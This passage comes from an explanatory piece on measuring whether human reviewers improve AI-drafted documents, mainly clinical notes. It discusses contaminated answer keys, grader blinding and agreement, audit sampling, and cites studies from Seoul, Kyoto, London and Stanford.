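An answer key is contaminated if the people who set it saw the AI's draft. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers to measure how much this matters. In the main part of the experiment, the workers assigned themes such as "mistrust or skepticism" to 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labeled each quote, and the key included the labels that at least three of them chose.

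GPT-4 had labeled the same quotes. Its labels had an average F1 score of 0.47 against an answer key made by people who had not seen them, and the same labels scored 0.79 against a key made by people who had seen them as suggestions. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of right labels that the model found, and its maximum is 1.

Some of the increase could be legitimate if the suggestions pointed out themes that people had overlooked. The task was also subjective, and the crowdworkers were not experts. But nobody can check whether GPT-4 was right by using an answer key that GPT-4 influenced.

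Contamination also makes graders look more reliable than they are. All five people chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface highlighted them in advance, compared with 8% when it showed no suggestions. Agreement between graders is weak evidence that an answer key is correct if they all read the same draft first.

For example, suppose 20 of 100 drafts contain an error, and reviewers correct 8 of them without making any other draft worse. The panel that sets the answer key reads the drafts first and misses 10 of the 20 errors, including 4 that the reviewers corrected.

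| | Correct key | Contaminated key |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 90 |
| Joint | 88 | 90 |
| Gain from review | +8 | 0 |

Both scores go up, but the benefit of review disappears. The reviewers get credit for 4 of their corrections, while the other 4 count as damage because they changed drafts the panel considers right.

A hospital that scores AI drafts against the notes its doctors signed would count every error the doctors missed as correct. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Amazon's translation service. Its translators correct machine output instead of translating from scratch, so their wording stays close to the old system's. A newer system can then produce a better translation and still score lower on BLEU, which measures word overlap with the translators' corrected versions.

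Having people write the answer key from the source material, without seeing any draft, keeps drafts from influencing it. If this is too expensive to do for every case, doing it for a random subset makes it possible to at least estimate how much the drafts influence the key.

### What graders should see

Graders should not know whether a final version came from a person alone, the AI alone or both together. A grader who distrusts AI may mark its work more harshly, which would make the arms of a study appear to differ in quality when they do not.

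In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how AI systems responded to different kinds of feedback after an error. Graders saw the four continuations one at a time, labeled A to D and in random order. They saw the correction only after locking all their ratings, because its wording could have revealed which continuation had received it.

Blinding can fail if AI drafts have a recognizable style. Researchers can check for this by asking graders to guess each version's source and seeing whether they do better than chance.

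The graders in this study knew each patient's final diagnosis. This helped them recognize risks, but it also made them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a past decision as less reasonable after learning the outcome. The AI judge also received the diagnosis, but its instructions were to assess each decision on the evidence available at the time and to accept reasonable alternatives. Such instructions may reduce the bias without removing it.

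Graders also need the material the AI used to write the draft, such as the recording or transcript of a consultation, because checking whether each statement in the draft is true won't reveal omissions. In Chen and colleagues' hospital cases, omitting time-critical actions was the most common type of failure, at 42.0%, compared with 15.0% for settling on a diagnosis too early.

Graders also need a rule for when to count an omission. Otherwise they could count the same missing blood test at every step of a patient's stay. Chen and colleagues counted an omission only if the action was due at that step or the AI had explicitly decided against it.

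### How far experts disagree

Before relying on their graders, Chen and colleagues ran a pilot in which all 10 rated the same 50 decisions, all of which the automated audit had flagged as errors. The graders had clinical backgrounds and the same instructions, but their agreement was barely better than chance.

The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the following calculation to more than two raters:

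kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. If two raters each answer "yes" half the time, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.16 means that they agree on 58%.

Disagreement of this kind shrinks the differences that a study measures. Suppose decisions are truly harmful in 55% of cases in one arm and 45% in the other, and each grader is right 70% of the time, whether or not the decision is harmful. Two such graders agree on 58% of cases if they make their mistakes independently, which gives the kappa of 0.16. A grader reports harm in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of cases in the first arm and 48% in the second, so the measured difference is 4 points when the true difference is 10.

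In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), where sensitivity is the share of harmful decisions graders recognize and specificity is the share of harmless ones they pass. The last two columns below apply this example's assumptions to all three questions in the pilot.

| Question | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between two graders | A true 10-point difference looks like |
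|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision contain an error? | 0.28 | 64% | 5.3 points |
| Could it cause moderate or severe harm? | 0.16 | 58% | 4.0 points |
| Is it clinically unacceptable? | 0.04 | 52% | 2.0 points |

To detect 4 points as reliably as 10, a study needs about six times as many cases. More graders per case also help. The majority of three such graders is right 78% of the time, which raises the measured difference from 4 to 5.7 points. But a majority vote doesn't correct a misconception that all three share. If graders can tell which arm a case belongs to, their mistakes may differ between arms, and the measured difference can then be too large or even have the wrong sign.

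Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If the graders had answered "yes" 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 82%, and a kappa of 0.28 would mean 87% agreement. The pilot contained only suspected errors, so its low kappa values do not prove that clinicians would disagree as much on an ordinary mix of cases.

The main study did use an ordinary mix, with sampling weights, and its graders still disagreed about harm. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that is also 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 for whether a final diagnosis was acceptable but only 0.23 for the severity of potential harm.

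Chen and colleagues therefore had a senior physician make some decisions instead of relying on the median grade. On their harm scale, 0 means no harm and 3 means a credible risk of death or permanent injury. If three graders give 0, 1 and 3, the median is 1, even though one grader thinks the patient could die or be permanently injured. A senior physician decided cases like this, as well as those in which a grader formally disputed a critical decision. Together, these cases made up 23.0% of decisions. In a random check of the rest, senior physicians reclassified only 2.0% between safe and unsafe or between acceptable and unacceptable.

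### Weighting errors by severity

Suppose one discharge summary contains five trivial errors, such as misspelled ward names, and another contains one serious error, a tenfold overdose of a blood thinner. The second summary looks better if we only count errors. If each trivial error has weight 1 and each serious error weight 10, the first summary scores 5 and the second 10, so the first ranks better.

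The weight of 10 is a judgment, and researchers should choose it before they see the results. They can also report the weight at which the ranking changes. Here the first summary is better whenever a serious error counts for more than five trivial ones, and readers who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above five.

Some professions have scales for grading errors, such as RADPEER in radiology and MQM in translation. Chen and colleagues used two scales, one for potential harm and one for whether a decision was clinically acceptable, because an unjustified blood test may be unacceptable but harmless. They also gave each decision the harm score of its worst element instead of adding the scores. Many small errors therefore can't outweigh a dangerous one, but a decision with three dangerous errors scores no worse than a decision with one.

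### Auditing decisions in daily use

Once an AI system is in daily use, nobody checks most of its cases against an answer key. An organization can still estimate the system's error rate if it keeps every unedited draft and has experts audit a random sample of cases. Without the drafts, auditors can't tell whether a correct final version started out correct or a reviewer fixed it. Complaints and incident reports can't replace the random sample because they include only errors that somebody noticed.

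The sample does not have to give every case the same chance of selection. Chen and colleagues oversampled cases that the AI judge had flagged, then weighted each audited case by the number of cases it stood for. Suppose an AI judge flags 100 of 1,000 notes, and physicians audit 50 of the flagged notes and 50 of the other 900. They find serious errors in 20 of the flagged notes and in 1 of the others. Each flagged note stands for 2 notes and each of the others for 18, so the estimate is 20 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 58 notes, or 5.8%. The unweighted result, 21 out of 100, would be far too high. (The estimate is still rough, since a single note contributes 18 of the 58.)

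An audit can also find no serious errors when some exist. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after zero errors in *n* cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/*n* (the rule of three). If an audit of 300 cases finds no serious errors, the rate could still be about 1%, or 100 serious errors a year in a hospital that issues 10,000 summaries annually.

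The rule assumes that the auditors would recognize every serious error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. Planted errors can show how many they miss.

### When reviewers rate their own drafts

It is easier to ask the people who use the drafts how good the drafts are. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* describes a 10-week pilot in 2025 in which Stanford researchers did this. Eleven hospital physicians received AI-drafted summaries of their patients' stays every morning. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the system produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 57% of cases.

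The physicians gave safety feedback on 100 summaries and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated most summaries as having no potential for harm, one as likely to cause moderate harm and none as likely to cause severe harm.

These ratings can't reveal the errors the physicians missed, which matter most for joint decisions. The physicians reviewing the drafts reported the omissions themselves, so the published study's statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review" had to be true. An independent grader with the full medical record could have looked for omissions the physicians missed.

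Only the one moderate-harm rating received an independent check. The draft summary said that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but not that the nine-day treatment had ended and that the oral drug was meant to prevent something else. Two investigators concluded that the summary posed no risk. Checking only the most alarming rating can lower the amount of reported harm but can't raise it. To find harm that the physicians overlooked, the investigators would have had to check summaries that the physicians considered safe.

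Even if the 100 summaries had been a random sample with perfect ratings, finding no severe errors would be consistent with a true rate as high as about 3%. The ratings also cover only the unedited drafts, so they don't measure how many errors remained in the summaries that physicians signed.

The pilot also shows that users' impressions can differ greatly from measurements. Physicians thought the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but time logs showed savings of about 3 minutes at best. Stanford's researchers suggest that physicians overestimated the savings because revising a draft felt like less effort than writing one. Physicians' reports of lower burnout are more informative because burnout is a matter of how they feel, but the pilot had no control group.

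### When the truth is visible for only some decisions

An organization can also withhold the AI's draft in a small, random share of cases to get a human-alone baseline under real working conditions. It can then compare outcomes with and without the AI, even if it doesn't learn the right answer in every case.

It is often hard to tell whether a final decision was right, because the decision itself can determine whether anyone sees the outcome. A bank learns whether an applicant would repay only if it grants the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to get around part of it by randomly withholding the AI's recommendation from the human decision-maker in some cases.

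At a bail hearing, for example, a judge either releases someone without a deposit or demands cash bail. If the judge releases someone who then fails to appear in court or commits a crime, the error is visible. If the judge demands cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, nobody can see the error.

The solution is to show the judge the AI's recommendation in a random half of cases. The two groups of defendants are then alike on average, so the share who would behave well if released is the same in both. If the judge releases more of these people in one group, unnecessary cash bail must be rarer there by the same amount. Invented figures show how this works:

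| Share of all cases | Judge alone | Judge with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, behaves well | 60% | 62% | +2 |
| Released, misconduct (error) | 10% | 9% | −1 |
| Cash bail, would have behaved well (error) | unknown | unknown | −2 |
| Cash bail, would have committed misconduct | unknown | unknown | +1 |

The overall error rate falls by 3 percentage points, although nobody knows how common unnecessary cash bail was in either group. The method works only if the recommendation affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. If the judge tells defendants about their risk score and they behave differently as a result, the calculation fails.

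The method can only give a range for the AI alone. When the AI would have released someone on whom the judge imposed cash bail, researchers can't observe what would have happened after release, and they have no comparison group from which to estimate it. They have to calculate the best and worst cases, which are close together if the judge and the AI seldom disagree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this to interim data on 1,891 first-arrest cases from Dane County, Wisconsin. The AI was a simple risk formula that used age and criminal history. Judges' decisions matched its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but their error rate did not change significantly. Following the formula alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

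The researchers calculated which severity weights would favor the judge over the formula. With failure to appear in court as the outcome, the judge was better if one unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one mistaken release. With violent crime as the outcome, the judge was better at weights of 0.35 or more. Below these values, the researchers could not determine which was better, and no weight they tried favored the formula.

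The framework covers only decisions with two options, so graders would still have to assess written documents. It also assumes that seeing the AI's output in one case does not affect the decision in the next. A doctor who has learned from months of AI drafts may write differently even on days without one, in which case the baseline would no longer show how doctors work without its influence.

### Whether reviewers add information

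Organizations may also want to know whether their reviewers have any knowledge that the AI lacks, but accuracy scores can't show this. In Alur and colleagues' bleeding study, physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted everyone above 1 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score with nine inputs, was right for 60%. The rule identified 98% of the patients who needed admission, and the physicians identified 99%. A hospital might conclude from these figures that the physicians contribute nothing.

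Alur and colleagues tested this by pairing patients who had the same values on all nine inputs, or nearly so. They then swapped the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs and checked whether the decisions became less accurate. If physicians knew nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping decisions between identical-looking patients would not tend to reduce accuracy.

Among 1,808 pairs of patients, swapping the two patients' decisions would have made the decisions less accurate in 66 pairs and more accurate in only 4. In the remaining pairs, both patients had the same decision or the same outcome, so a swap would not have affected accuracy. Random swapping almost never produced decisions as accurate as the real ones (p < 0.001). Physicians evidently used something that the score leaves out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners.

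The result applies to any algorithm restricted to those nine inputs. A language model that reads the whole chart might have the information about blood thinners too, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with that model's output as the input.

Shah and colleagues object that information is valuable only if it changes a decision. Suppose missing a disease is five times as bad as treating a healthy person, so treatment is the better choice whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/6. An AI estimates 40%, and a radiologist's reading lowers this to 25%. The new estimate may be much better, but the patient is treated either way because both estimates exceed 1/6.

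One test of this used the five radiologists' chest X-ray readings and an image classifier. When both kinds of error had equal weight, the more information a radiologist added to a case, the more that information tended to be worth, with an average correlation of 0.48. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed findings, the decision threshold rose to 5/6, and few readings could move a case across it. Review had an estimated value of zero for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Even in the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, 97.4% of the readings would not have changed the decision.

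If reviewers have time for only some cases, the most uncertain drafts are not always the best ones to give them. Shah and colleagues did better by estimating in advance how likely a review was to change the decision and how much the change would be worth. Their method had an advantage when many cases lay near the threshold, but picking the cases closest to the threshold worked about as well when few did.

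## Measuring what the reviewer's edits added or removed

An organization with an answer key and saved copies of the AI's drafts can measure what its reviewers contribute. Graders score each case twice against the same standard, once as the AI drafted it and once as the reviewer signed it, without knowing which version they are reading. Both versions have to come from the same cases, because if a hospital compared this month's signed notes with last month's drafts, an easier mix of patients could make the reviewers look more helpful than they were.

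The graders list the errors in each version and match the two lists. An error only in the draft counts as corrected, one in both versions as missed, and one only in the final version as introduced. Suppose a draft discharge letter has the wrong dose for one drug and omits an allergy. The doctor fixes the dose, overlooks the missing allergy and, while shortening the letter, deletes the date of a follow-up appointment. The letter had two errors before review and has two afterwards, so comparing the totals would not show that the doctor corrected one error and introduced another.

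Graders also have to decide whether to count errors by fact or by letter. If a letter contains 40 facts and one is wrong, 2.5% of its facts are wrong, but the whole letter counts as wrong. A doctor who wrongly changes only one in 1,000 correct facts will introduce an error into about 4% of letters this long. Either unit works as long as the draft's error rate, the correction rate and the damage rate all use the same one.

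### When review removes more errors than it adds

Let *e* be the share of drafts that are wrong, *c* the correction rate and *d* the damage rate. Review makes a share *ec* of all drafts right and a share (1 − *e*)*d* wrong, so:

net value of review = *ec* − (1 − *e*)*d*

This is positive only if *ec* + *ed* is greater than *d*. Review therefore helps only if:

*e* > *d* / (*c* + *d*)

Take a reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong drafts and damages 2% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts.

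| Wrong before review | Corrected | Damaged | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 16 | 136 |
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 78 |
| 48 | 19 | 19 | 48 |
| 30 | 12 | 19 | 37 |

The break-even error rate is 0.02/0.42, or about 4.8%. The reviewer is just as careful in the last row as in the first, but has fewer errors to find and more correct drafts to spoil.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the correction rate *c* to the damage rate *d*, which is 20 for this reviewer. If just 1% of drafts are wrong, the ratio must exceed 99 for review to help, so a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors could damage no more than 0.4% of correct drafts.

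A second reviewer with the same rates would reduce the 78 wrong documents to about 65, and a third would reduce them further, but no number of such reviewers would reduce them below 48. In practice a second reviewer would probably do worse, because the errors the first one missed tend to be the hard ones.

In Schoeffer and colleagues' recidivism experiment, reviewers corrected 13% of the AI's wrong predictions and made 15% of its correct predictions wrong. At those rates, review would have helped only if the AI had been wrong more than 54% of the time, but it was wrong on about a third of cases.

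Few studies of documents report both rates. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, comes close. Experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in the AI's output, and with 10% of its correct output. If the experts had changed every output they disagreed with, and every change to a wrong output had corrected it, the break-even would have been 0.10/0.54, or about 19%. But the experts often recognized a bad output without changing their own rating, so these figures describe what they noticed, and the rates for their edits could have been quite different.

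### What happens as drafts improve

The formula implies that if a hospital installs a better AI and leaves its review process unchanged, the review could start to add more errors than it removes.

Some AI drafts already compare well with doctors' writing. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes an April 2025 test at a Dutch academic hospital, where eight blinded clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries. The unedited AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a study of five London hospital sites that used GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model. In that study, 26.2% of the AI's summaries scored 3 or higher for potential harm from missing or incorrect information, compared with 45.1% of clinicians' summaries.

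A rate of 26% is still far above the 4.8% in the example. For whole documents drafted by models like this one, a reasonably careful reviewer probably removes more errors than they add. Under the formula, review is more likely to add more errors than it removes in narrow tasks such as copying a figure from a form, where drafts can be right 99% of the time.

The usual reply, which is correct, is that *c* and *d* change as the drafts improve, but they can change in either direction. If a new model stops making careless slips, the errors that remain are harder to spot. Beck and colleagues' participants caught slips far more often than mistakes about the reporting rules, so removing the slips would lower the correction rate even if people checked as carefully as before. People may also check less as drafts improve. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems reviewed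 drafts of which 30% were wrong. A reviewer that was told the error rate was 3% looked things up less often and let more errors through, though this result is only suggestive about people.

The damage rate may also fall, since a reviewer who finds little to fix makes few changes. If the correction rate falls to 20% and the damage rate to 0.5%, the break-even drops from 4.8% to 2.4%. If the correction rate falls to 10% while the damage rate stays at 2%, the break-even rises to about 17%. An organization therefore can't reuse the rates it measured with last year's model.

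Another reply is that errors differ in severity. In the last row of the table, review corrects 12 documents and damages about 19. The review still reduces total harm if the errors it corrects are, on average, more than 1.6 times as serious as the errors it introduces. This could easily be true of a doctor who catches overdoses and occasionally deletes a useful detail.

The share of draft errors that are serious seems to vary a lot. Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that two thirds of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits contained at least one error. But the average potential harm was 0.57 on a scale up to 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or more. *For the record* cites research in which 44% of hallucinated sentences and 16.7% of omissions could have changed a patient's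 diagnosis or treatment if nobody had corrected them.

When most errors are trivial, the value of review depends on whether it catches the few serious ones, so it makes sense to calculate the correction rate for those separately. It also helps to record how easy they are to notice. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* uses a separate class for transcription errors that change the meaning in a way that isn't immediately obvious, and grades the clinically significant ones from low harm to death.

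### Emergency notes in Seoul

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) scored AI-drafted notes, the versions physicians had edited, and notes the same physicians wrote by hand. Most studies of AI-drafted notes score only the drafts or only the edited versions. The researchers used a small model based on Meta's Llama 3, which they had fine-tuned on 592 emergency cases from a large hospital in Seoul.

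Six emergency physicians each wrote discharge notes for the same 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited the AI's drafts for those cases, presented in random order. This gave 300 manual notes and 300 edited notes. All six physicians edited the same 50 drafts, so each draft appeared six times in the comparison. Three other physicians rated the manual note, the draft and the edited note side by side on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which was which.

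| | Manual | Draft | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical utility | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Median writing time | 69.5 s | – | 32.0 s |

The edited notes beat the manual ones on every measure and took less than half the time, but they were slightly less correct and less complete than the drafts the physicians had started from. A hospital that compared only the edited and manual notes would miss this decline and conclude that the combination of physician and AI works well. Perhaps the physicians cut some useful text to make the notes shorter. The ratings can't confirm this, because the researchers did not count the errors that editing introduced.

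The loss of correctness is small. The difference of 0.07 is equivalent to graders taking one point off in 7 of every 100 ratings. The graders also agreed less about correctness than about anything else, with an intraclass correlation of 0.39 (1 would mean perfectly consistent ratings). And because they saw every draft six times, they may have started to recognize the drafts. When Song and colleagues counted only each grader's first rating of each case, the edited notes were still more concise than the drafts, but the other differences were no longer significant. This analysis used only a sixth of the ratings, so it could have missed a small real difference. The study gives fairly good evidence that editing did little to improve correctness, but only weak evidence that it made the notes less correct.

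The effect of editing also depended on the type of case. The edited notes were the most clinically useful of the three when emergency physicians had managed the patient alone, but the unedited drafts were the most useful when a specialist had been consulted.

Song and colleagues also audited the 50 drafts for errors and found six omissions and one confabulation, in which the AI described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians deleted the confabulation, a correction rate of 83% based on a single error. The physician who left it in was the least experienced.

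Song and colleagues checked whether the items missing from the AI drafts appeared in the physicians' manual notes. The items were also missing from 21 of 36 manual notes, which the researchers take as a sign that they were unimportant. It could also mean that the physicians and the AI tend to forget the same things, in which case the physicians would have trouble catching these omissions in a draft. It would have been more useful to check whether the physicians restored the missing items when they edited the drafts, but the study does not report this.

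The order of the sessions is another weakness. Every physician wrote by hand first and edited second, so they had already worked through all 50 patients that day before they saw the drafts. The break between sessions lasted an hour, compared with four weeks in the prostate crossover. Memory and practice probably account for some of the 37 seconds saved and some of the improvement over the manual notes. Song and colleagues could have separated these effects from the effect of the drafts by having half the physicians start with the drafts.

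But the fixed order can't explain why the edited notes scored below the drafts, because already knowing the cases should have made the physicians better at correcting the drafts.

In a trial at Kyoto University Hospital, physicians' edits clearly improved AI drafts of clinical documents. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned physicians in the eye department to edit AI drafts or write from scratch. Seventeen of them completed the documents for six simulated patients, and graders scored overall quality from 0 to 10.

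| | Manual | Draft | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Referral letters | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

The Kyoto drafts were worse than the doctors' own documents, while the Seoul drafts were better than the doctors' notes on everything except conciseness. The two results fit the formula, since review can improve weak drafts more. But these are only two studies, and their specialties, documents and scales differ. In Kyoto a single expert graded all the documents for each case, and these graders correctly guessed that a summary was manual 76% of the time, so the blinding was imperfect. Editing didn't reliably save time compared with writing from scratch. It took about a minute less for summaries and a minute more for referrals, and neither difference was statistically significant.

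### Edit distance and acceptance rate

Grading both versions takes expert time, but software can calculate edit distance and acceptance rate automatically. Edit distance is the number of words or characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. Translators use related measures to estimate how much work a machine translation leaves them. The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that reviewers sign with few or no changes.

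*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which 31 physicians changed a median of 9% of the AI's words and left 15% of the notes untouched. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. The physician who changed 1.9% may have received excellent drafts or barely read them, and the one who changed 69.3% may have fixed many errors or just disliked the AI's style.

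Many edits are stylistic, and an edit such as moving a paragraph can change a hundred words without changing any facts. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* wanted notes that didn't "read like a transcript", and one called the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians turned long paragraphs into bullet lists and moved details of past surgery into the right section, but also corrected names and doses.

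The most dangerous errors may need very small edits. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the software turned "Rapamune 4 mg", a transplant drug, into "Verapamil 4 mg", a heart drug. Correcting that one word can do more for the patient than rewriting the rest of the page. The edit distance would be the same if a reviewer mistakenly changed "Rapamune" to "Verapamil".

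The number of drafts that reviewers edit can be misleading, as a 2026 trial in a paediatric emergency department shows. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes the trial's preprint. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of these drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, such as claims with no basis in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded into the wrong words.

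Clinicians edited 83% of the drafts, but that figure alone doesn't show how carefully they checked for each type of error. They corrected 82% of the unsupported additions and 27% of the abbreviation errors. With so few errors, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93% for additions and from 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but those ranges don't overlap. The correction rate for the two types combined was 55%. If the next version of the AI made the same abbreviation errors but no unsupported additions, the combined rate would fall to 27%, even if the clinicians worked exactly as before.

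Edit distance would hide the problem further, because deleting an invented sentence changes many more words than correcting an abbreviation. Clinicians may have missed so many of the abbreviation errors because a wrong expansion can look plausible.

The trial is less informative about harm. Nobody rated a discrepancy in the 117 final records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5% on the rate of such discrepancies. Families understood the documents equally well in both groups. Yesil's summary gives no count of errors that the clinicians introduced, so the net value of their review is unknown.

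Acceptance rates have similar problems. In the London study, physicians judged whether they would sign each summary with minor or no edits, and AI summaries passed 22 percentage points more often than clinicians' summaries. This shows that the drafts looked acceptable to physicians reading them retrospectively, but the researchers needed the separate harm scores to assess safety.

These automatic figures still have some uses. If an audit shows that 10% of drafts are wrong but reviewers edit only 3% of drafts, they can't be correcting more than 30% of the wrong ones. A list of the changed passages also reduces the work of grading, because any error the reviewer introduced must be in one of them. Graders still have to check the rest of the document for errors the reviewer missed, including omissions.

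### Where review removed most of the errors

*For the record* cites the strongest result in favor of review, a drop in speech-recognition errors from a study by Zhou and colleagues. The study's percentages are the shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error.

Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that doctors at two American healthcare organizations dictated in 2016. Speech recognition software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the note at each stage with a careful transcript of the recording.

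| | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 14.7% | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 7.8% | 21 |

People removed a net 447 of the 468 errors, and transcriptionists accounted for 427 of those. Transcriptionists check text for a living and can compare it with a recording. The software also left them many errors to find, more than 7 per 100 words, and some were obvious nonsense, such as "cereal high resolution anoscopy".

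The physician's stage is the closer comparison for settings where a doctor alone reviews an AI draft. Physicians cut the remaining errors from 41 to 21, still a substantial benefit. But some evidently signed without reading closely. Transcriptionists had put question marks where they couldn't make out a word, for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant.

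The study's standard was what the doctor said into the recorder, so a dose that the doctor misremembered would count as correct. The people who wrote the standard transcripts also used the transcriptionists' versions as a reference while they listened. This could have hidden some of the transcriptionists' mistakes, although repeated listening and checks against medical records make a large effect unlikely. The error totals are also net figures, so physicians may have corrected 25 errors and introduced 5, or corrected 20 and introduced none.

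### Review time per error prevented

Review can remove more errors than it adds and still be a poor use of time. Dividing the time per review by the net value of review gives the time spent per error prevented:

minutes per error prevented = minutes per review / (*ec* − (1 − *e*)*d*)

*For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. With the correction rate of 40% and damage rate of 2% from the earlier example, the editing time per net correction rises steeply as drafts improve.

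| Share of drafts wrong | Errors prevented per 1,000 drafts | Review time per error prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 10% | 22 | 3 hours 25 minutes |
| 6% | 5 | 14 hours 25 minutes |
| 3% | none (7 added) | – |

The Seoul study allows a rough version of this calculation. Editing 300 notes at about 32 seconds each took 160 minutes and removed the confabulation five times, so each removal took about 32 minutes of editing. This ignores any errors the physicians introduced and the other benefits of their edits, such as shorter notes.

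Whether 32 minutes or 14 hours is too much depends on how much harm an error does. *Counting the Bandages* does the calculation for the opposite case, in which people save time but make more errors. It uses an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it. Without AI, 84.5% got the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4, 70.6% did, in 30.9 minutes. The consultants using GPT-4 saved 6.8 minutes each but made about 14 more errors per 100 people, so they saved roughly 49 minutes for each additional error. Using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if someone could later find and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

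The same reasoning can decide which parts of a document to review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads individual fields, such as the total on an invoice. If *r* is the chance that a field is still wrong after review, *k* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss from an error, then review pays when the chance that the field is right is below:

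1 − *r* − *k*/*L*

Suppose a review costs $1, an error costs $200, and 2% of reviewed fields are still wrong. A person should then check any field with more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong, which is a confidence threshold of 97.5%. If an error costs only $20, the threshold falls to 93%. When error costs differ between fields, a single threshold would therefore send some fields to review unnecessarily and miss others that need it.

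The simple rule assumes that *r* is known and doesn't depend on how good the draft was. But a reviewer who corrects 40% of errors leaves 60% of them in place, so fields that are more often wrong before review are also more often wrong after it. Substituting the correction and damage rates for *r* changes the condition to:

*e* > (*d* + *k*/*L*) / (*c* + *d*)

With the same costs and the reviewer from the earlier example, review is now worth its cost only for fields with more than about a 6% chance of being wrong, up from 2.5%. An organization that took its reviewers' effectiveness for granted would send them many fields on which review costs more than it saves.

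Reviewers may spend much of their time on edits that don't prevent errors. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes a study of how long physicians spent editing AI-drafted replies. Edits to clinical interpretations took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall. A clinic with this pattern could reduce review time by giving the AI better scheduling information, while physicians continue to check the clinical content just as carefully.

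## Testing whether reviewers are anchored by the draft

Comparing drafts with final versions shows which errors reviewers left in, but not why. When a doctor signs a discharge letter with a wrong dose, the draft may have misled them, or they might have written the same wrong dose without it. The hospital needs to know which, because changing how it presents drafts won't help doctors who would have made the mistake anyway.

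Anchoring is the unjustified part of the draft's influence on the reviewer, so testing for it requires measuring both how far the draft moved the final version and how far it should have. Agreement with the draft doesn't prove anchoring, because if 95% of drafts are right, a reviewer who accepts nearly all of them may be reviewing correctly.

Researchers mostly test for anchoring in four ways. They compare reviewers with a control group that gets no drafts, record each reviewer's judgment before showing the draft, plant errors in drafts, or randomly assign reviewers different drafts of the same case.

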